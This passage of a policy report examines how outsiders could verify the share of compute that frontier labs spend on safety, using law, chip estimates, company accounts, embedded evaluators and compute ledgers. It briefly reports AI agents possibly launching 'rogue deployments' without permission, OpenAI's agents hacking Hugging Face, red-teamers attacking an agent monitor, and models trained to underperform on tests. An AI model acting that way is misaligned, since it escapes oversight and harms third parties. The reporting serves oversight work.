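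IFP recommends that labs voluntarily publish a breakdown of their compute, and argues that the public interest outweighs concerns about commercial sensitivity. It does not want Congress to require the breakdown. It would limit legal mandates to information about risk management, and it wants to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody could misuse. Its suggested categories are pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, research outside training, and commercial inference. These are kinds of computation, and safety work would fall into several of them.

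The distinction IFP draws is hard to maintain, since a lab's compute for alignment and monitoring is arguably information about how it manages risk. The same report recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for evaluating AI, write guidelines for managing rapid AI progress. One suggested subject is the appropriate allocation of resources between capability research and techniques for monitoring, control and alignment. Nobody could tell whether labs followed such a guideline unless the labs reported their allocation.

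### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Compute item | Recipient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation duty | Training compute and energy for each model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Leaves out most experiments and research agents; no purpose |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Resources for evaluation teams; board oversight of compute for risk management | AI Office; public summaries with removals | No required amount or total; alignment and interpretability missing |
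| California SB 53 | Threshold of 10^26 operations | Public (framework); Office of Emergency Services (internal-use summaries) | Resources are not a required topic |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No allocation duty | Public (framework); state (incidents) | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028, with no figure to check unless the lab has stated one | Auditor | Depends on what the lab has promised |
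| California SB 813 and AB 1405, as introduced | None | State | Concern certifiers and auditors only |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 to 2025 | Large training runs; capacity of large clusters | Commerce Department | Revoked; did not cover how labs used their clusters |
| FRONTIER Act, bill of 2026 | No breakdown | Public (framework); Commerce Department | Covers risk assessments and incidents |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None | Committee of the company's own board | Voluntary; audits test controls |

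### Making a false claim punishable

It is unclear whether publishing a misleading safety share in a blog post would break the law. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Anthropic's 6 percent figure might count as a statement about how it manages that risk, because it includes dangerous-capability evaluations. But a lab could argue in court that the number described its research budget in general, and a judge could reasonably agree. Consumer-protection and securities law may also apply, but somebody would have to show that the number misled customers or investors.

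The legal position is clearer if the claim is in the lab's framework, because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. A lab could write: "In each calendar quarter, at least 5 percent of our R&D compute, in H100-equivalent hours, will go to alignment, interpretability and dangerous-capability tests. We do not count mixed work. We will publish the result within 30 days." If the lab then used 3 percent, it would have broken the law even if it admitted the shortfall. Reporting 5 percent would be a separate violation, because the lab would have made a false statement about its compliance.

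Precise wording matters because SB 53 excuses a statement that the lab made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. If the lab had promised only "substantial compute for safety", it could defend almost any number. Even with a promise of 5 percent, it could defend many numbers unless the framework also had a rule for borderline cases. The checklist for a checkable claim is therefore useful to prosecutors as well as readers.

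Only California's Attorney General can sue for these fines, and doing so would still require evidence. SB 53 does not give the state a routine right to inspect a lab's job logs, so a case would probably start with a subpoena or a report from an employee, whom the law protects against retaliation. A lab that redacts part of its framework must keep the unredacted version for five years, which helps in a dispute about the text but not in one about chip-hours.

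The fines are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every 13 minutes. If two thirds of that compute went to R&D, as in the first half of the year, one percentage point of R&D compute was worth around $65 million that quarter. A lab that missed its minimum by a point would save far more than one fine, unless it were fined for many violations or its reputation suffered enough to outweigh the savings.

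A lab also has little reason to volunteer a minimum in its framework, because doing so creates a legal risk that its competitors do not have. The lab can remove the minimum later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which at least makes the removal public. It would be more reliable for the Legislature to add resources to the list of topics that every large developer's framework must cover. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of who and what the law covers.

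The EU could act without new legislation. The AI Office could formally ask a signatory how many chip-hours its evaluation teams received, and a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion for a false answer. The AI Office has firm grounds for asking this, because signatories to the Code commit to giving evaluators adequate compute. It would have weaker grounds for asking how a lab divides all its compute between safety and capabilities. The Code has no rule on how much a lab should spend on alignment research, and the lab could object that the answer was irrelevant to its compliance. The AI Office's best argument would rest on Measure 8.2, which calls for appropriate computational resources for managing risks. It is hard to judge whether those resources are appropriate without knowing how much compute goes into the work that creates the risks.

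## Estimating total compute and its main uses from public data

Calculating the share of compute a lab uses for safety requires knowing its total compute. No law makes labs publish that total, so outsiders estimate it from electricity figures, cloud bills, chip sales and satellite images of data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave such estimates for five labs in September. Anthropic is one of the five, and in October its plan to sell shares made a better source available, its own accounts.

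### From electricity to chips

OpenAI is the easiest lab to estimate because it has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later, and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into chips in four steps:

1. Decide what the gigawatts refer to. OpenAI could mean the computing equipment alone or the whole building, including cooling. The model gives the first meaning a 90 percent probability, and under the second it divides by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. With allowances for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own number, the median comes to 1.95 gigawatts.
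2. Work out which chips OpenAI added each year. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so its additions should resemble what Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
3. Divide the power among those chips. An H100 takes about 1,275 watts, including its share of the server, and the newer GB200 takes 1,833. Other equipment adds roughly 14 percent.
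4. Convert the chips to H100-equivalents and add them up.

The compute estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. With 1.95 gigawatts, OpenAI could run about 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.4 million H100s. The model's estimate is 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. It converted that total to a rate of spending at the end of the year and divided by the price of a chip-hour, which gives 1.64 million chips. The two methods use different inputs, so their agreement for the end of 2025 is good evidence for the estimate. For the end of 2024, however, they give 384,000 and 506,000 chips, about a third apart.

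Errors of this size in the total carry over to the safety share. If OpenAI published an accurate count of its safety chip-hours, and it came to 6 percent of the median estimate of its total, the true share could be anywhere from 4.8 to 8.4 percent. A lab could therefore understate its total by a fifth to improve its percentage, and nobody outside could tell.

### Labs that disclose less

Anthropic has not published its power capacity. Epoch AI starts from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo to investors and allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 because the memo describes a competitor. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips use about half of the power. These chips provide 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips. The average is about 865 per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Raising Trainium2's assumed share of the power from 20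 to 80 percent lowers the estimate by only 15 percent.

Anthropic's cloud spending fits the memo's power estimate less well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42 percent of what OpenAI spent, while the memo estimates its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year, which is physical evidence of a large fleet.

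For labs inside larger companies, the parent's fleet is the starting point. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, going by estimates of its chip purchases, and perhaps 69 percent of them were up and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's models and research use 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

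0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

Applying 46 percent to the 3.42 million running chips gives DeepMind about 1.58 million. The finance chief did not say whether "half" referred to power, dollars or computing capacity. The other two percentages are mostly judgment.

The estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs depends on how many of its chips Meta uses to recommend posts and advertisements instead of developing frontier models. The evidence includes offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast that recommendations took 50 to 60 percent. Epoch AI's median estimate for the lab's share is just over half, and it calls its own range "vibe-sy".

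SpaceXAI is easier, because its parent, SpaceX, has described its two large data centres near Memphis in its own share-sale filing. The results for all five labs are:

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (median) | 90 percent interval | Largest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Which chips it rents |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Its share of Google's fleet |
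| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Its share of Meta's fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | When new chips came online |

The September announcement had 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, a difference well within the interval.

Chip sales limit how much compute the five labs could have had in total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million, which is below that range, but any one of them could be badly wrong without pushing the total above it.

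### What the estimates leave out

The table's totals are estimates of capacity. Epoch AI does not model how busy the chips are, so a chip that a lab rents and leaves idle counts as "used". Calculating safety's share of the chip-hours in use therefore requires a smaller total, and outsiders do not know how much smaller.

The table also treats some of the compute used to serve customers inconsistently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own clouds, but Anthropic pays for the chips that run it, so Anthropic's total includes them. Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models in 2025 and paid for the chips itself, so Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Including them could raise that total by up to about 25 percent. If both labs gave the same compute to safety, OpenAI's safety share would look larger because, under their contract, Microsoft paid for those chips.

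The model also doesn't separate research from inference. For that, Epoch AI relies on reported spending, which suggests that OpenAI used more than half of its compute for R&D in 2024 and split it about evenly between R&D and serving its products in 2025. Most of the 2024 R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. There are no comparable public figures for DeepMind or Meta's lab.

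The figures are also almost a year old, and the fleets have grown quickly. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. In May Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's Memphis data centres, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

### Reading Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic amended its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, a week after filing it. Someone checking the share of compute spent on safety against the filing would look for the total cost of compute, the cost of serving customers, what the company includes in R&D, and how it divides shared chips among these lines.

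Anthropic's total compute spending is well supported by public data. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives $18.808 billion for the first nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which also leaves $8.945 billion for the first half.

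The total also fits the estimates of Anthropic's chips. If its fleet grew from 1.19 million H100-equivalents in January to about 1.67 million in June, allowing for Colossus 1 and the expansion of the Indiana campus, it had roughly 6.2 billion chip-hours available over the half-year. Dividing the total by those hours gives about $1.44 an hour, which is within the $1.30 to $1.60 range for long-term rentals in 2025 from an industry survey that Epoch AI cites. The check is rough, because Anthropic may pay far more for some of its capacity, but it would probably show if the total were wrong by half.

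The 27 percent of the compute bill that went to serving customers is a maximum, because cost of revenue usually includes some other costs, such as customer support. If $200 million of the $2.38 billion went to things other than compute, the share would be 24 percent.

The $5.93 billion left for training, research and internal use (66 percent of the bill) is a minimum because Tom's Hardware also subtracted its highest estimate for free access to Claude. The split depends on how Anthropic assigns the cost of its shared chips, which it has not disclosed. Invoices from Amazon or Google will not show what a chip was used for.

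A company about to sell shares has a reason to prefer an accounting rule that counts hard-to-classify chip hours as R&D, such as hours when chips stand ready for a surge of customers. If Anthropic moved 5 percent of its compute bill from R&D to cost of revenue, its margin after serving costs would fall from 85 to under 83 percent, and R&D's share of compute would fall from 66 to 61 percent. Auditors look at how a company allocates its costs, but the half-year figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited.

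### From 66 percent to 4 percent

The estimate that safety gets about 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute comes from multiplying R&D's share of the compute bill (66 percent) by safety's share of R&D compute (about 6 percent). Both numbers are uncertain. R&D's share could be as high as 73 percent if free access to Claude cost nothing, which would raise the estimate to 4.4 percent. "About 6 percent" could mean anything from 5.5 to 6.5 percent. Together, these uncertainties give a range of 3.6 to 4.8 percent. On a fleet of 1.67 million H100-equivalents, 4 percent is equivalent to about 67,000 H100s running around the clock.

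The calculation multiplies a share of dollars by a share of chip-hours, but the price of a chip-hour varies. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term commitments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), and described it as significantly more expensive than capacity under its longer contracts. If it cost twice as much per hour, it would account for about half of the quarter's bill but a third of its chip-hours. Whichever workload used the more expensive chips would then have a larger share of spending than of chip-hours.

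The dates do not match either, since the accounts cover January to June and the 6 percent comes from a week in mid-July. Anthropic's compute bill rose from about $5.5 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third, so it may have been running a different mix of jobs in July. The mix can shift a lot in a year, as serving customers took up to 44 percent of the compute bill in the first half of 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026.

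Another problem is that not all internal use is research. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai 2026) reports that the company's sales and operations teams also use Claude. If that work took a tenth of all compute, R&D would have 56 percent and safety 3.4 percent. Anthropic says that the value of its internal Claude use, at the prices it charges customers, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. In April that value passed the monthly cost of the company's staff, excluding stock. These figures are the closest thing in the accounts to a measure of AI labor, but prices are a poor guide to compute. Customers paid $16.29 billion in the first half for service that cost $2.38 billion to provide, so the chips behind internal use might cost only about a seventh of its stated value.

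Most of these problems don't change the estimate much. If R&D's share of chip-hours that week was anywhere between 50 and 80 percent, safety's share of the total was between 3 and 4.8 percent. The estimate is much more sensitive to the 6 percent figure for safety's share of R&D chip-hours. The accounts can't be used to test that figure, because Anthropic would have reported the same revenue, R&D expense and loss if it had really been 2 percent.

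### Why the accounts stop at R&D

Alignment and capability research appear on the same line of a financial statement because costs are grouped by business function, and both are part of developing the next product. Both would normally meet the accounting and tax tests for R&D, and a company that rents its chips records the cost of either as an expense in the period when it uses them.

Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million. If Anthropic had moved all of it from interpretability to a training run, its income statement would not have changed. An auditor would still have been right to approve the accounts, because an auditor's job is to find errors that would mislead investors about the company's finances.

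Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its certificate of incorporation commits it to developing AI responsibly. Delaware law requires such a company to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public purpose. That statement could be a good place for Anthropic to report the share of its compute that goes to safety, along with the total and the period covered.

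### What other developers' accounts contain

OpenAI has not published accounts, but its audited statement for 2025 leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series by Cape Fear Advisors, reports revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, of which close to half went to Microsoft. Epoch AI puts R&D spending at about $19 billion, of which only about $8 billion went to compute and the rest to salaries, data and other costs. R&D's share of OpenAI's costs, 56 percent, therefore overstates its share of compute, which was about half. If safety took 6 percent of R&D compute at OpenAI too, it would be 3 percent of total compute, compared with 4 percent at Anthropic.

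SpaceX owns most of its chips, so it records their cost as depreciation over their expected life. A new data centre can therefore add a lot of compute but only a small expense in its first year. SpaceX also reports its AI lab together with the social network X. Their combined R&D expense of $1.176 billion in 2024 is an upper limit on the lab's spending on rented chips for research, which was probably much lower.

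Alphabet, Google's parent, reports the cost of its shared AI research within a line called Alphabet-level activities, which came to $16.76 billion in 2025 and also includes philanthropy, some legal costs and fines. Some of the compute that serves DeepMind's models to businesses appears under Google Cloud. Epoch AI treats the Alphabet-level line as only weak evidence that DeepMind's research budget was comparable with OpenAI's.

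Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but this barely limits the share that could go to frontier AI. Suppose 70 percent of the spending was for AI and the other 30 percent all went to the core business. Recommendation systems would then need only 21 percent of the total to bring the core business to 51 percent, and the remaining 49 percent, or 70 percent of the AI spending, could go to frontier models.

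When a lab's own accounts are this vague, its suppliers' accounts sometimes help. CoreWeave, which rents chips to several AI companies, disclosed that two customers provided 45 and 20 percent of its $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026. No other customer provided more than 10 percent. Epoch AI identifies the two as Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta also had a CoreWeave contract, so it must have been paying at most $800 million a year at the time, about a third of the contract's eventual rate. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful part of its revenue through the cloud companies that buy its chips.

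## Who may look inside, and on what terms

To check Anthropic's 6 percent figure, an outsider would need records that only the company holds, such as job logs, team budgets and research plans. A lab that shows these to an outsider usually decides what the outsider may open, for how long, and how much of the result the public may read.

### Five degrees of access

The invented lab claimed that 25.9 million of the 432 million H100-equivalent hours it used for R&D in June went to safety research. An outsider with only public documents can judge whether 432 million hours is plausible given the lab's electricity and money, but has to take the 25.9 million on trust.

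A lab may also answer questions. The outsider could ask which borderline projects the lab counted as safety, or what share of compute went to safety in May. The answers come from the lab's own staff, but the outsider can check them against one another and against the published figure, and a false answer in writing leaves evidence.

In a supervised query, the outsider asks for totals, such as chip-hours by team and week. The lab's staff run the query on the job database, and the outsider gets the totals without seeing any single job. The totals would show that the invented lab's safety teams used 12 million of their 25.9 million hours in the week before a model release, but not whether the database covers every cluster or whether a job labelled "interpretability" was related to interpretability.

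An outsider with an employee-level account can test that job's purpose by opening it, reading its code, finding the plan behind it and messaging the researcher who started it. But ordinary employees do not see everything at their company, so an evaluator with a researcher's permissions might be able to judge a hundred jobs and still have no access to the cloud invoices that would confirm the total.

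An on-site checker with access to the systems can compare the lab's inventory with the machines in the racks and take logs directly from the software that assigns jobs to chips. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the cloud companies that own most of the machines would have to agree to this access.

| Access | Total R&D compute | Compute logged as safety | Purpose of that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Rough estimate | No | No |
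| Answers to questions | The lab's figure, explained | The lab's figure, explained | The lab's description |
| Supervised queries | Yes, for clusters in the database | Yes, for clusters in the database | No |
| Employee-level account | Depends on permissions | Yes, for jobs the account can open | Yes, job by job |
| Physical presence and system access | Yes, site by site | Yes, from original logs | Only with code and staff as well |

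### Promises to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would give outsiders similar access. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will be able to follow the company's decisions about how to build models and speak directly to staff.

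The announced work consists of testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, but that would not cover the 6 percent safety share, which is a measurement and not a commitment. Its separate plan to have evaluators monitor the measures it published in September would cover the share. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so it is unclear how they would monitor it.

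Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. The company gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers access for evaluators instead. An evaluator might therefore see the whole allocation but be allowed to publish only a conclusion about it.

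OpenAI is further behind. On 9 October it said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. On 22 October METR published the results of a narrower arrangement. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found new vulnerabilities. They had deep access to that one system, but this doesn't help outsiders check how OpenAI divides its compute.

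### What METR has seen

METR's earlier reports give a better idea of what access means in practice. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning they would keep running without people's knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust. The executive summary does not cover how the companies divided their compute, which METR did not need to know to answer its question.

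METR also used non-public materials from Anthropic to review the automated research section of the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk was very low, but METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. After further exchanges, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version. An evaluator without access to a lab's systems can therefore still get a claim corrected, provided it can publish its disagreement.

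METR has come closest to compute data in its investigation, from 12 August to 29 October, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The summary includes training compute in many domains, spending on inference for AI agents over time, headcounts, and gains in how well the company uses its chips. It does not mention the split between safety and capability research, but Anthropic redacted METR's detailed description of the data, so METR may have seen that split and been unable to disclose it.

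METR was already working inside Anthropic when the company published its safety share on 17 September. The data on agent spending could have helped test that figure, because Anthropic's two percentages imply that AI-led work used at most about half of R&D compute. But METR's main findings are about the speed of progress and don't show that the 6 percent is right.

The investigation does show how inside access can change an estimate. Anthropic's own document for its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), because it included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR also compared the public and private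 versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The length of the visit also mattered, because METR's view of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. A visit of a week or two could have left it confident in a wrong conclusion.

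### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. At minimum, they wanted no frontier lab to own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and they wanted the evaluator's payment not to depend on its findings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

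NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. Neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. If that business is significant, Accenture fails the letter's test, because it could lose work unrelated to the evaluation if it found that Anthropic had overstated its safety share.

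METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. METR accepts free use of the companies' models, and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some lab staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with lab employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and an auditor with no contacts at frontier labs may not know enough to recognize a training job.

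Labs mostly choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from its management, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted in August that it had not done so. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government require each lab to give several assessors employee-level access, and average their risk estimates using the same weights for every company. The same method could be used to estimate the share of compute a lab devotes to safety. If three assessors estimated 4, 6 and 7 percent, the lab could not remove the lowest estimate by renewing only the contract of the assessor who estimated 7.

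The companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the final text, which METR counts as an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it. In a survey of the share of compute each lab spends on safety, a right to leave silently would make the industry look better than it is. If four labs had shares of 6, 5, 4 and 1 percent, the average would be 4 percent, but the published average would rise to 5 percent if the lab with 1 percent withdrew. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a table of safety shares would do.

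Anthropic had stronger rights over the autumn report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose only how much access it had, that redactions had been made, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Similar terms might be tolerable for an audit of compute, since a result such as "the share was between 5 and 7 percent" is useful even without the logs. The contract would have to exempt that result from redaction before the audit began, while neither side knew what it would be.

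Evaluators can rarely insist on the terms they want. SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. Several evaluators have adopted a standard under which at least 20 business days are often considered necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants legal mandates for outside evaluation. The Illinois audits due from 2028 are a first step toward such mandates.

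### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees willing to explain things. On 8 October 2026 three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. The company had dismissed them the week before. Over the summer OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a software company, and OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack. Two of the three researchers had worked on the investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

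Korbak wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. By his account, OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

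OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denies ever dismissing anyone, including them, for raising concerns. It has given no further details and says it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

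The two sides therefore seem to agree that contact with outsiders played a part. They disagree about whether that contact broke the rules and whether it was the true reason. The messages might settle whether it broke the rules, but they are not public.

The dispute matters for an audit of compute even if OpenAI is right, because an evaluator who finds a job labelled "alignment" may need to ask the person who ran it what it was for. That person will say little if a misjudged answer could end their career. The access agreement could reduce this danger by listing the subjects staff may discuss with the evaluator and naming someone to ask when they are unsure. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators. METR's publication of 22 October is only weak evidence either way, because the three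 weeks of testing may have come before the dismissals.

### Reasons for secrecy, and possible answers

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in METR's autumn report. He said that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is strong for training methods but much weaker for the share of compute that goes to safety. A rival could learn from that share roughly how a lab divides its chips, but not how to use them better.

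Security is a more serious objection to giving outsiders an account. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But every evaluator with access to a lab's code gives thieves another target, and a small nonprofit is probably easier to break into than a frontier lab. An evaluator who works only on the lab's own machines and takes nothing away adds less risk.

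Checking whether compute reported as serving customers actually did so raises privacy concerns. Auditors could settle most cases from account names, payments and traffic volumes, without reading any conversations. But they would have to read requests to detect an outside company secretly producing training data for the lab, because it would otherwise look like any other large customer.

The AI Futures Project proposes handling trade secrets by letting auditors decide what stays secret. Labs would publish the code and results of the safety work that counts toward a required minimum. Researchers could ask auditors, who would have the full records, to approve further redactions, and the auditors would make sure that any capability progress came out. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a lab might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research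 less relevant to the lab's real models.

An AI auditor could be allowed to see more than a human one if the parties erased its memory after use, since a human cannot forget a training method on request. The lab and an outside body would first agree on a model, a set of questions and the form of the answers. The model would run on the lab's machines, read every log, plan and line of code, and return only the agreed answer. The parties would then delete that copy and its notes. If the answer is a safety share rounded to a whole percentage, its 101 possible values carry less than 7 bits of information, too little to describe a trade secret. The model could also read every job instead of a sample. The AI Futures Project suggests having AI auditors review all of a lab's AI research for the narrower purpose of finding out whether the lab has trained its models to underperform on tests.

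The lab would control the machines, however, so it could give the auditor doctored records or tamper with the model. Erasing the memory would also erase the reasons for the answer. If a regulator later disputed the figure, nobody could check why the auditor had counted a particular job as safety research. The parties could keep its reasoning in a sealed file for a court to open, but then a copy of the secrets would survive. A lab that knew which model would do the reading could also test project descriptions on its own copy until it found wording that made capability research pass as safety work.

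## Building and reconciling a record of all compute used

An auditor with access to all of a lab's records might still confirm a false safety share, because some work may never have been recorded. A compute ledger makes such gaps easier to find. It accounts for every chip-hour, used or idle, so its entries must add up to the total chip-hours the lab had available. Dean and Larsen have published the most detailed plan for one so far, as part of a proposal to slow AI progress by moving compute away from capability research. They designed it to catch labs that hide capability work, and it is useful but less well suited for checking how much compute goes to safety.

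### From a job to a published figure

Under the plan, a lab sets up a database with an entry for every job on its chips. Each entry has the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of job:

- An R&D entry has the job's owner, code and datasets. It links to any jobs or agents that the job started, and to the agent that started it, if there was one.
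- An entry for customer requests has the customer's account key, the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and whether the exchange fed into training. The lab also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to store one.
- An entry for internal inference has the same fields, plus links to any research jobs that the model launched.
- An entry for a monitoring model links to the workloads it watches.

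The first entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log is a training job of 96,000 chip-hours on GB200 chips. The entry also lists a user name, a script and a dataset, so an auditor who doubted it could question the user and read the code.

The links are most useful for AI labor. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to improve a training method, and the agent uses 500 chip-hours of inference and starts 40 experiments that together use another 20,000. Without links, the database has a small entry for the agent and 40 entries that appear unrelated to it. With links, an auditor can trace all 20,500 hours back to one request. The lab could also publish the compute that runs its agents separately from the compute its agents direct, which would clear up the ambiguity in Anthropic's figure for AI-led research.

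The lab then converts its chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and publishes the conversion ratios. An auditor should count each type of chip before this step, because conversion can hide an error. A job that runs for 100,000 hours on Google's TPUv7 chips uses about 230,000 H100-equivalent hours. If the lab mistakenly logged it under Amazon's Trainium2, it would count as 66,000. The number of physical chip-hours would still be right, but the record would be missing 164,000 H100-equivalent hours. The ratios also depend on which chip feature the lab compares. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that an inspector can examine memory and the connections between devices as well as operations per second. If the lab published all of these figures, readers could try other ratios.

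Next, AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The lab also estimates its idle compute, and then publishes the result, for example every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give two examples of what a disclosure could look like, one for a lab with no limit on capability research and one for a lab that has cut it back:

| Use of compute | No limit | With a limit |
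|---|---|---|
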